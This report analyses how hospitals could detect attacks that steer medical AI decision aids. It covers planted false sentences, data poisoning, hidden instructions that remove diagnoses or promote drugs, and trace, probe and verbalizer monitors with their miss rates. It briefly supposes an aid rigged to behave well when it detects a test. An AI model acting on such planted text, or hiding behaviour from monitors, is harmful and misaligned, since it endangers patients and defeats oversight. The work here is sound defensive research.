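A supervisor model can assess advice for which nobody has written a rule. Clusmann and colleagues tested this by using a second copy of the model as its supervisor. The supervisor received the first answer, searched the image for malicious content and then either repeated the answer or gave its own. They also tested an instruction to behave ethically, and the two measures together, on 54 attacks per model.

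None of the three measures worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The paper reports one clear success, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it came from the ethical instruction, not the supervisor.

This isn't surprising, since the supervisor processed the same image and had the same weaknesses. Suppose an attack fools each of two models 60% of the time. If their failures were independent, it would fool both in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6). If the same images fool both models, the attack still succeeds 60% of the time, and the second model adds expense without adding protection.

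A hospital could choose a supervisor from another developer or keep the suspicious letter away from it, but neither is a complete solution. Different models often fail in the same way, as they did with the sham guidelines that lacked a warning. A supervisor that never sees the letter can't tell whether the advice suits the patient. The oncology study used 2024 models, which are now out of date. A current model might be a better supervisor, but the study gives no way to estimate how much better.

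### Comparison with a knowledge graph

A reference check compares the model's claims with a source that the model didn't write. The source is often a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "this drug treats that disease". The software finds the medical terms in an answer and the relation between them, then looks for the same relation in the graph. If the graph has no match, the software flags the claim.

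The best-known test is a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, which is also the source of the earlier finding about 0.001% of training tokens. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, explains that they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, where the work took place, reports that the most popular open benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models, so a hospital that relied on those scores would have had no warning.

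The knowledge graph did much better. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, in close to real time. Artsi and colleagues give the same figure, along with an F1 score of 85.7% and a precision of 81.3%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and F1 combines it with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

The reported precision of 81.3% is probably a misprint, because a detection rate of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7% imply a precision of 80.3%. Either way, about one alarm in five was false. The false-positive rate depends on how much of the test material was harmful. If half of it was, the graph flagged about 23% of the harmless passages.

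The 91.9% applies to false claims from poisoned models, which a graph is best at finding, so it is weak evidence of how well a graph catches slanted advice. The graph also needs protection. Medical knowledge graphs often come from published papers, and Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigate whether an attacker could use a language model to generate text that corrupts them. If so, the same false paper could mislead both the aid and its monitor. A reference that experts maintain by hand would be safer, but new drugs would take longer to add, and the monitor would flag correct advice about them in the meantime.

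### Acceptable advice and omissions

All three output monitors have trouble detecting manipulation when the resulting advice is acceptable. Several blood thinners may suit the patient with the irregular heartbeat. If an attacker steers the aid towards one of them, as the labelled advertisements did in the Mount Sinai experiment, the dose is right, the claims are true and a supervisor would probably agree with the choice. A monitor can't detect this steering from the answer alone, because an aid that hadn't been manipulated might have given the same answer.

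Omissions are also hard to catch, because a monitor needs an independent way to determine what belongs in the answer before it can detect that a warning is missing, whereas a false statement can be checked directly. Models also leave things out when there is no attacker. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of 100 emergency visits in which 47% of GPT-4's discharge summaries omitted something clinically relevant. A monitor that flagged every such omission would raise an alarm on nearly half of the clean cases, and staff couldn't tell which few alarms came from attacks.

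Requiring the aid to fill in a fixed form, with sections for allergies, interactions and alternatives, helps a little. Software can then detect an empty section, though not whether the section on alternatives leaves out the best one.

The software could also run the case again with one of the retrieved passages left out. If the recommendation changes from one blood thinner to another when a particular guideline passage is missing, that passage determined the recommendation, and a pharmacist should read it. Testing five passages takes at least six runs, one with all of them and one without each, and more in practice because a model's output varies between runs anyway. The test measures a passage's influence but can't detect dishonesty, since a genuine guideline should change the advice too. A person still has to judge whether the passage should have that influence.

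### Statistics across many cases

Steering that no single answer reveals may show up in a few hundred. The hospital records how often the aid recommends each drug and compares this with earlier months. If the usual share is p and there are n cases, chance alone gives the monthly share a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The drug advertisements raised the advertised drug's share from 35% to 47.6%. If the hospital investigates whenever the share is more than three standard errors above 35%, the limit with 300 cases is 43.3%, and a shift to 47.6% would cross it about 93% of the time. With 100 cases, the limit rises to 49.3% and the chance falls to about 37%. A large hospital could therefore notice such a shift within a month, while a small clinic might need most of a year.

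An attacker who steers only a few patients is much harder to find. If planted text reaches one case in a hundred and always works, the share rises from 35% to 35.65%. The hospital would need about 48,000 cases for that increase to reach three standard errors. Statistical monitoring is therefore nearly useless against someone who wants to harm one patient, although it is a good defence against a supplier who wants more sales.

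The share can also change for innocent reasons, such as a new guideline, a shortage or a lower price. If the vendor has steered the aid since its first day, the records contain no period without steering to use for comparison. The hospital would have to compare its prescriptions with those of hospitals that use a different aid, or with its own from before it had one.

### Planted test cases

Staff can also periodically test the aid with invented patients for whom experts have already agreed on the correct treatment. These cases have to go through the real system, with its current documents, memory and standing instructions, because a test on the vendor's clean copy would miss a poisoned guideline in the hospital's library.

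If steering changes the advice in 40% of the relevant cases, ten relevant test cases have a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.6¹⁰). But if the attacker targets a group that makes up one patient in 200, a hospital that picks test patients at random needs about 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a wrong answer. The hospital would do better to write tests for the decisions that someone would pay to influence. Even those tests would miss a backdoor with a secret trigger phrase unless they contained the phrase.

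Goh and colleagues think that complex cases, in which the model has to reason through a diagnosis or a treatment plan, are more likely than exam questions to expose a poisoned model. They offer no measurements to support this, but it is plausible because the exam-style benchmarks missed the poisoning. Test cases must also look like real ones, because a dishonest vendor could instruct the aid to behave well whenever it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's engine software cut emissions when it detected an emissions test.

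### Fake rating profiles

For a recommender that relies on ratings, the monitor checks the history of each account. It looks for bursts of ratings, accounts that agree with each other far more than ordinary users do, and new accounts whose few ratings all favour the same seller. The site can then hold back the suspicious ratings and see whether the ranking changes without them.

Suppose an item averages two ratings a week. Twenty false ratings in one week would be easy to detect, because chance would almost never produce that many. But only five false ratings would typically bring the week's total to seven. If honest ratings arrive independently, an item receives seven or more by chance in about one week out of 220. On a site with 1,000 such items, four or five would reach that total in an average week without any attack.

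The small attack can also do the most damage for its size if the accounts copy the tastes of a target group, as in the earlier example of collaborative filtering. The timing of the accounts' ratings reveals little, so the monitor has to rely on how similar the accounts are to each other. Similarity is a weaker sign here because the honest users in the group also resemble each other.

### Legal duties in the European Union

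The EU's AI Act sets oversight and security requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or prescribes a particular monitor.

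These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as a purely military planning aid.

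## Can a monitor read steering in the model's reasoning or internal state?

Steered advice can look normal, as in the blood-thinner case, but the planted text had to influence the model before the answer appeared, and signs of that influence may be visible earlier. A monitor can try to read the reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a reasoning model writes as it works towards its answer. It can also try to read the internal state, which is the set of numerical activations inside any language model while it processes a case.

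### False sentences in exam questions

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and had a language model write a plausible false sentence supporting each wrong option. They asked each question with and without one of these sentences, and counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Across 11 model configurations, attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. In most successful attacks, the model chose the option that the false sentence supported, so the attacker could usually choose which wrong answer the model gave.

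The attacks' success depended heavily on where the sentence seemed to come from. They succeeded 69.5% of the time when it seemed to come from a guideline or discharge note, 65.2% when it had no stated source and 18.5% when it was the patient's own belief. More reasoning had mixed effects, lowering the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 39.6% to 36.1% but raising it against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%.

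Access to true information helped more than a warning that the added text might be false, which lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points. When the prompt contained a true sentence supporting the right option and false sentences supporting all the others, the average success rate was 18.7%. On the hardest questions, a web search tool reduced the rate from 81.5% to 16.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the rate was still 40.7% for Flash-Lite.

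Some of the counted failures may be reasonable answers, because clinicians and clinical researchers who reviewed a sample of the questions judged that the original answer was still correct after the addition in only 84.3% of cases. The same panel found that 34 of 89 model responses (38.2%) were wrong, incorporated the false claim and could cause serious harm. But 75 of the 89 responses were wrong, a higher share than in the benchmark as a whole, so failures were probably overrepresented in the sample and the 38.2% shouldn't be applied to all attacked answers.

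### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of these questions to test whether anyone could tell that a false sentence had changed an answer. They compared the benchmark's fabricated evidence with a bare assertion, which names the same wrong option as correct but gives no medical reason.

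They tested three models. GPT-5.4 is a commercial model whose trace OpenAI doesn't release. The other two are open models with visible traces: gpt-oss-120b, which is nearly as capable as GPT-5.4, and the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B below). The table shows how often each model chose the false option.

| Model | No false sentence | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
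| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 43% | 62% |
| R1-14B | 12% | 63% | 73% |

The bare assertion worked better on every model, and the gap was largest for the most capable one. Perhaps a model with more medical knowledge can recognise a false medical claim, while an assertion without reasons gives it nothing to check. The effect also depended on the assertion's apparent source. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion seemed to come from an authority, but only 4 points more often when it came from the patient.

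These rates depend on the exact set-up. Fabricated evidence overturned 19.3% of GPT-5.4's correct answers here, compared with 36.1% in the original benchmark. The questions overlap heavily, so most of the difference probably comes from the different prompts. Chance also affects the results for the weakest model, R1-14B. On a subset of questions, it changed from a right answer to a wrong one 20.5% of the time when the researchers asked again with nothing planted. But it chose the attacker's option in only 5.2% of those repeats, compared with 69.4% after fabricated evidence and 86.0% after a bare assertion.

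### Disclosure in traces and answers

Linzmayer and Elhadad then took 1,153 questions with one kind of false sentence, always without a stated source. A language model checked whether each trace and each final answer mentioned the false sentence. A human annotator agreed with the model 97% of the time on a sample of 100 texts.

The two open models mentioned the steering sentence in 81% to 98% of their reasoning traces, but the share of final answers that mentioned it ranged from 7% to 90% across all three models. R1-14B mentioned fabricated evidence in 90% of its answers, and the other two models did so in about half of theirs. A doctor would be least likely to see the bare assertion mentioned, although it steered the models most. R1-14B mentioned it in 27% of answers, GPT-5.4 in 13% and gpt-oss-120b in 7%.

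Even a mention of the fabricated evidence may not warn her, because the study counts an answer as disclosing that evidence when it repeats the false claim as the model's own knowledge. She would then see a confident medical statement with no sign that someone had planted it.

She also can't draw a conclusion from an answer that doesn't mention the attack. GPT-5.4 chose the false option in 61% of the answers that did not mention the bare assertion, but in only 2% of those that did not mention the fabricated evidence. To interpret the omission, she would have to know which attack she was facing.

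A planted false sentence can influence a reasoning trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 such traces from R1-14B that ended in the false option. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the original question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. If the model still tended to choose the false option, the partial reasoning must have carried the influence. The typical trace reached a 50% chance of the false option about 35% of the way through when the planted sentence offered fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. This suggests that a bare assertion leaves less slanted reasoning for a monitor to find, but the study has no matching traces from questions without a planted sentence, where a model may also settle on its answer late.

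### A monitor that reads the trace

Linzmayer and Elhadad used GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than GPT-5.4, as the monitor. It read a clean copy of the question and either the trace or the final answer, then scored from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the choice. It saw neither the planted sentence nor the correct answer. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of clean outputs would trigger it, then counted how many steered choices the monitor caught. How tolerable that false-alarm rate is depends on how rare attacks are.

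They tried a plain prompt and a guided one that described typical signs of steering, such as a conclusion that the reasoning before it doesn't support.

| Text the monitor read | Caught with plain prompt | Caught with guided prompt | Guided prompt, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b trace | 46% | 78% | 65% |
| R1-14B trace | 18% | 41% | 29% |
| R1-14B answer | 18% | 32% | 13% |
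| gpt-oss-120b answer | 9% | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 answer | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The guided monitor caught 78% of steered choices when it read the best set of reasoning traces, and at most 32% when it read any set of answers. Having a trace to read isn't enough, since R1-14B's traces were typically about seven times as long as gpt-oss-120b's but much less useful. The monitor gave right and wrong answers to clean questions almost the same scores, so it doesn't seem to have merely flagged wrong answers.

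The 78% is probably too optimistic for a hospital. Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the guidance after studying the data they tested it on, so the figure doesn't show how well the guidance would work on new cases. The 46% from the plain prompt doesn't have this problem, but both figures benefit from giving the monitor a clean copy of the question, which lets it notice that the model relied on a claim that isn't in the case. A hospital normally wouldn't have a clean copy, because making one requires finding the planted text first. Its monitor would read the same contaminated record as the aid, where the claim would appear to have support.

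Most of the monitor's success also comes from traces that mention the planted sentence. All but 29 of about 1,400 steered gpt-oss-120b traces did. The monitor scored steered traces that mentioned the sentence higher than clean ones 95% of the time, compared with 77% for those that didn't.

### Why withheld traces matter to a hospital

The companies behind the leading commercial models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't release full reasoning traces, so a hospital that builds its decision aid on one of these models can monitor only the answers.

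On the 1,153 questions with a bare assertion, GPT-5.4 chose the false option 734 times. The guided monitor had only the answers and missed about 81% of these cases, or 595. The open model gpt-oss-120b was easier to steer and chose the false option 856 times, but the monitor could read its traces and missed only about 21%, or 180. GPT-5.4 therefore had more than three times as many undetected steered answers, even though it resisted attacks better.

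A hospital that expects few attacks would still do better with GPT-5.4. Without an attack, GPT-5.4 answered 78% of the full set of questions correctly, and gpt-oss-120b answered 66%. On these figures, attacks would have to affect roughly a quarter of all cases before gpt-oss-120b produced fewer undetected errors overall.

A provider could also run the monitor itself and alert the hospital without sharing the trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that OpenAI's August 2026 containment plan for its next frontier model relies on monitors that read the trace, so this is technically possible. But those monitors interrupt high-risk activity, which probably wouldn't include a slanted choice between two antibiotics. The hospital would have to ask for a monitor that looks for steering, and would need some way to test it.

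### Linear probes

A monitor of the internal state doesn't depend on what the model writes. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and w₁ to wₙ and b are values learned from labelled examples. To build a probe for prompt injection, researchers run the model on many texts with injected instructions and many without, then adjust the weights until the texts with injections score high and the others score low. The trained probe takes very little compute to run because it needs only one multiplication for each activation.

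Probes can detect injections accurately. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on PIShield, a probe that works before the model has written anything. PIShield had an average false-positive rate of 0.5% and missed 1.4% of injections.

But a probe is trained to detect one property in one model. PIShield was trained to recognise injected instructions, so it would probably miss plain false statements, as input screens also do. Detecting a new kind of attack requires new labelled examples and retraining. A probe also returns only a number, so a pharmacist who received an alarm would not know what was wrong.

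### Turning activations into text

A verbalizer is a language model that turns activations into a description a person can read. In May 2026 Anthropic published a way to train one without labelled examples, in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method pairs the verbalizer with a reconstructor, a second model that has to recover the activations from the description alone. If h is the original list of activations and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the squared distance

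‖h − ĥ‖².

The two models start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers train it on ordinary summaries of text. They then reward it when its description lets the reconstructor closely reproduce the original activations. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often got the theme right but the details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check important findings by other methods.

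Hauke and colleagues used verbalizers that Anthropic's researchers had released for open models, without any further training. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google that can read images, receives a discharge letter or a medical image and writes its answer.
2. Software runs the model once more over the input and the answer, and records the activations for each token of the answer at layer 41 of 62. Each token gives 5,376 numbers.
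3. The verbalizer turns each of these lists into a short description, and the software joins the descriptions together.
4. Another language model, the judge, reads the joined descriptions and decides whether someone has manipulated the case. Separately, it judges the answer under the same instructions.

The judge doesn't receive the letter or image, so an instruction planted in either can't reach it directly. It also isn't told whether it is reading descriptions or an answer. But its prompt lists the kinds of manipulation to look for, including false reassurance, promotion of a product and obedience to a concealed instruction, so the experiment measures detection of known types of attack.

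### Detection of omitted diagnoses and promoted drugs

Hauke and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 discharge letters and 19 images. In one attack, the planted instruction made the model leave out the patient's diagnoses. In the other, it made the model favour two particular drugs for high blood pressure while presenting this as neutral advice. They delivered each attack in two forms, as an instruction in ordinary language and as text that imitated the technical format of a system instruction.

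| Attack | Input | Delivery | Flagged from internal state | Flagged from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted diagnoses | Text | Ordinary language | 98% | 4% |
| Omitted diagnoses | Text | Imitated format | 90% | 2% |
| Omitted diagnoses | Image | Ordinary language | 95% | 21% |
| Omitted diagnoses | Image | Imitated format | 79% | 32% |
| Promoted drugs | Text | Ordinary language | 78% | 24% |
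| Promoted drugs | Text | Imitated format | 14% | 0% |
| Promoted drugs | Image | Ordinary language | 95% | 53% |
| Promoted drugs | Image | Imitated format | 79% | 21% |

In all eight conditions, the judge detected significantly more attacks from the internal state than from the answer. It flagged 0% to 5% of clean cases from either source.

The monitor did worst against the most effective attack. In text, the imitated format made the model recommend one of the promoted drugs in all 50 cases, and the monitor flagged only seven. The ordinary-language version worked in 35 of 50 cases and was easier to catch, partly because in 30 of the 50 answers the model cited an institutional note to justify its choice.

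The omission results look better, but the attack was very crude. The planted instruction replaced the whole list of diagnoses with a short, cheerful paragraph. A judge that never sees the letter can't detect that anything is missing, which explains the 2% and 4%. A doctor who had asked for the patient's main diagnoses and received none would probably notice, and software that checks a form for empty sections would probably catch it too. A realistic attacker would remove one diagnosis and leave the rest, and Hauke and colleagues did not test whether the internal state reveals that kind of omission.

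The samples are also small. One false alarm in 50 clean letters is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 10%, and with 19 images, a single case changes the rate by 5 percentage points.

Two physicians, a second-year resident and a board-certified specialist, reviewed 234 of the answers under the same conditions as the judge. They flagged almost none of the answers with omitted diagnoses. They did much better than the judge on the same answers when drugs were promoted in images, with average detection rates of 87% and 74%. The monitor's rates from the internal state, 95% and 79%, were not significantly higher, so a careful human reader of the answer would have been about as useful as the monitor in that condition.

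Each physician agreed with the judge on about 82% of answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.36 for one physician and 0.26 for the other. Hauke and colleagues attribute these low values to the small number of flagged answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the two physicians reached a kappa of 0.78 with each other on the same sample. The judge evidently misses things that physicians see, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of the internal state. No physician checked the verbalizer's descriptions.

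Hauke and colleagues repeated the text conditions on Llama-3.3-70B. The omission attack was just as visible in its internal state, with detection rates of 98% and 100%. For promoted drugs, the rates fell to 34% with ordinary language and 12% with the imitated format. The judge also flagged 12% of the clean cases in that task, so the monitor gave no useful signal for the imitated format.

A separate experiment tested whether Gemma's internal state could give a warning before the model answered, using 20 openly harmful medical requests and 20 harmless ones. While the model was still reading, descriptions of its internal state showed a safety concern in 11 of the 14 requests that it went on to refuse and in none of the harmless ones. But the descriptions also showed this concern in harmful requests that the model went on to fulfil, so the concern didn't predict whether it would refuse. Steered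 cases usually contain ordinary medical questions, so results from openly harmful requests are a poor guide to them.

### Does a verbalizer describe the model or itself?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, and it may report that knowledge instead of reading the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two older methods and small models. They taught one model facts about invented people, and a verbalizer that had never seen those facts failed to read any of them correctly from the model's activations. In the reverse test, where only the verbalizer had been taught the facts, it still reported them as if they came from the other model's activations, with accuracy between 12% and 50% depending on the method and the question.

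Hauke and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that their clean cases rule out invented signs of attack. A verbalizer that reported nonexistent manipulation would do so for clean letters too, and the judge flagged hardly any of those. This is a good answer for detection on Gemma, but a weaker one for promoted drugs on Llama, where the false-positive rate was higher.

The reply doesn't rule out that the activations simply contain traces of the planted instruction, which the verbalizer then repeats. Li and colleagues showed that software can reconstruct much of a model's input from its activations. If that is happening here, the monitor would still work, but it might take more computation than checking the letter directly. Hauke and colleagues compared the internal state only with the answer, so someone would have to run an input screen on the same letters and images to find out.

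A better test of a verbalizer uses information that the model can't or won't state when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) builds such tests, including one that involves identifying the native language of someone who has written an essay in English. It first checks that the information is hidden by asking the model directly in 32 ways.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training itself. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, but not that the description is true. Experiments support this objection. In an artificial test where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalizers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. According to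 *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), longer training makes descriptions better predictors of a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. That paper proposes a different training method, which limited their growth in three model families.

False details are less of a problem for an alarm than for an explanation. An alarm works if the descriptions differ reliably between manipulated and clean cases, whether or not they are true. But a pharmacist who investigates an alarm might look for a drug or document that the verbalizer made up. Šekrst and Geld also worry that a regulator would treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof that there was no manipulation. That conclusion could be badly wrong, since the attack that worked 50 times out of 50 triggered only seven alarms.

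### Access, cost and untested attacks

A hospital can read a model's internal state only if it has access to the activations, which ordinary commercial services don't provide. Hauke and colleagues don't address this problem directly, but their experiment used open models and publicly released verbalizers, which a hospital with enough computing power could run itself. For a closed model, the provider would have to run the monitor. This is technically possible, since Anthropic has used verbalizers on its own models, including in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

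A hospital that runs an open model may also adapt it to local patients, which changes the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that a verbalizer still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining. Reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest of the paper's four models.

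The method takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer writes a separate description for every token of the answer. Checking a 300-token answer with 100-token descriptions means generating 30,000 tokens. Hauke and colleagues suggest combining the verbalizer with a numerical classifier, which needs little compute, to close the gap for the imitated format. A hospital could also run the classifier on every case and the verbalizer only on the cases the classifier flags, which would save money but miss whatever the classifier misses.

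All the attacks in their experiment were instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the internal state reveals a false laboratory result or a doctored guideline. The model may process such a document exactly as it would a genuine one, in which case there may be nothing unusual to read. Detecting steering that was trained into the model is also untested in medicine. The closest evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who gave automated auditors a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditors with a verbalizer found the cause more often than those without one, and could do so without seeing the training data.

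## How much protection is left after false alarms and adapting attackers?

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In tests by Linzmayer and Elhadad, the best monitor read an open model's reasoning and caught 78% of steered answers with a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose a hospital group runs this monitor on 100,000 consultations, and an attacker has steered the advice in 100 of them. The monitor flags 78 of those and misses 22. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995, so only 78 of its 5,073 alarms (about 1.5%) are real.

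If the attacker has steered 1,000 consultations instead, the monitor raises 780 real alarms and 4,950 false ones, so 13.6% of its alarms are real. This share is higher only because more consultations were steered, and the monitor is no more accurate than before.

### Stricter thresholds

The ratio of real to false alarms is

(b / (1 − b)) × (d / f),

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The hospital can't choose b, but it can change d and f by moving the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. The table shows the effect for the two prompts that Linzmayer and Elhadad gave the monitor, the guided one and the plain one.

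| Monitor | False-positive rate | Caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Real share of alarms | Real share with 1,000 steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 5% | 78 | 4,995 | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Guided | 1% | 65 | 999 | 6.1% | 39.6% |
| Plain | 5% | 46 | 4,995 | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| Plain | 1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 8.3% |

For the guided monitor, the stricter threshold misses 13 more attacks but removes about 4,000 false alarms. If each alarm takes five minutes to check (an invented figure), the workload falls from 423 hours to 89. The looser threshold therefore requires about 26 hours of staff time for each extra attack it catches. That would be worthwhile to prevent a fatal dose but excessive to prevent a slanted choice between two equally good drugs.

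At the stricter threshold, the plain monitor loses 37 of the 46 detections, and its remaining alarms are no more likely to be real, because the detection rate falls as fast as the false-positive rate. Because the guidance came from the test data, a hospital's own results could be closer to the plain monitor's.

If 1 in 1,000 cases is an attack, a monitor that catches 65% of attacks would need a false-positive rate of about 0.065%, or one false alarm per 1,500 clean cases, for half of its alarms to be real. The test contained only 1,153 clean answers, too few to show whether any threshold achieves that rate.

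### Alarm fatigue

The closest evidence on how staff would treat these alarms comes from software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

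*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so the reviews changed about one in 40 of the prescriptions they covered. In the first example above, only one steering alarm in 65 is real, so staff would have even less reason to take the alarms seriously.

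False alarms also affect how people treat the real ones. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding alerts can become a habit, and clinicians then overlook ones that could prevent harm. If staff overrode 88.2% of steering alarms whether or not they were real, they would act on about 9 of the 78 attacks that the monitor caught.

This is probably too pessimistic, because doctors don't override at random. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where time is short. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Clinicians may also override more specific alerts less often. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which concerns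 painkiller alerts based on a patient's genes, they overrode 882 of 2,361 (37%). Poly and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by potential harm and explaining why each one appeared. A steering monitor that returns only a score can't provide that explanation.

### Monitors that fail together

A hospital can add a second monitor to catch attacks the first one misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation. If the monitors miss an attack with probabilities m₁, m₂ and so on, and they fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability m₁ × m₂ × …. Suppose the second monitor catches half of all attacks. It would catch 11 of the 22 attacks the first one missed if the two fail independently, but none of the 22 if they fail on the same cases.

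The second monitor adds false alarms as well. If it also has a false-positive rate of 5%, and its false alarms are independent of the first monitor's, the hospital can combine the two in either of these ways:

- An alarm from either monitor counts. They catch 89 attacks but raise about 9,740 false alarms, so 0.9% of alarms are real.
- An alarm counts only if both monitors agree. They catch 39 attacks and raise about 250 false alarms, so 13.5% are real.

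Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors miss the same actions. The monitors decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database, and the test included 560 actions they should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these. They both missed the same action 29 times, compared with about 6 expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of the models both missed only 7 actions, close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent.

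Yang expresses this as the number of independent monitors that would give the same result:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two language models are worth about 1.3 monitors (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105), while the rules and one model are worth about 2.1.

A monitor's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other monitors. An extra package of rules reduced the rule set's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but caught a few that such groups had missed. A hospital should therefore test a new monitor together with the ones it already has.

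Monitors built on the same or closely related models are especially likely to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two related Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. A hospital that picks the two most accurate models could therefore get less extra protection from the second than it expects.

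Shared training data is another likely cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. But part of the correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. People with similar training also make similar errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

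Even unrelated monitors can fail together if they rely on the same evidence. The false kidney result that misleads a dose table would also mislead a language model that reads the same record, no matter who developed the model. Fixed rules failed most independently in Yang's test, but they can't catch a slanted choice between two safe blood thinners. To catch that, the hospital would need monitors that are more likely to fail together.

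Yang also found that the results depended on how the test counted cases that a monitor sent to a person. One model sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those 47 counted as caught or missed. If staff ignore most alarms, many of these cases are really misses.

### Tests with adapting attackers

No attacker adapted to the monitors in Yang's test. Elsewhere, attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what a monitor will catch once attackers know about it.

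A better test would give independent testers a full description of the monitoring layer and let them revise their attacks. The test report would state how many attempts they had and the detection rate against their best attack, because a real attacker wouldn't keep using methods that failed. The testers should also attack the whole layer at once. Yang warns that even a pair of monitors as good as two independent ones may offer little protection against an attack aimed at the cases both miss.

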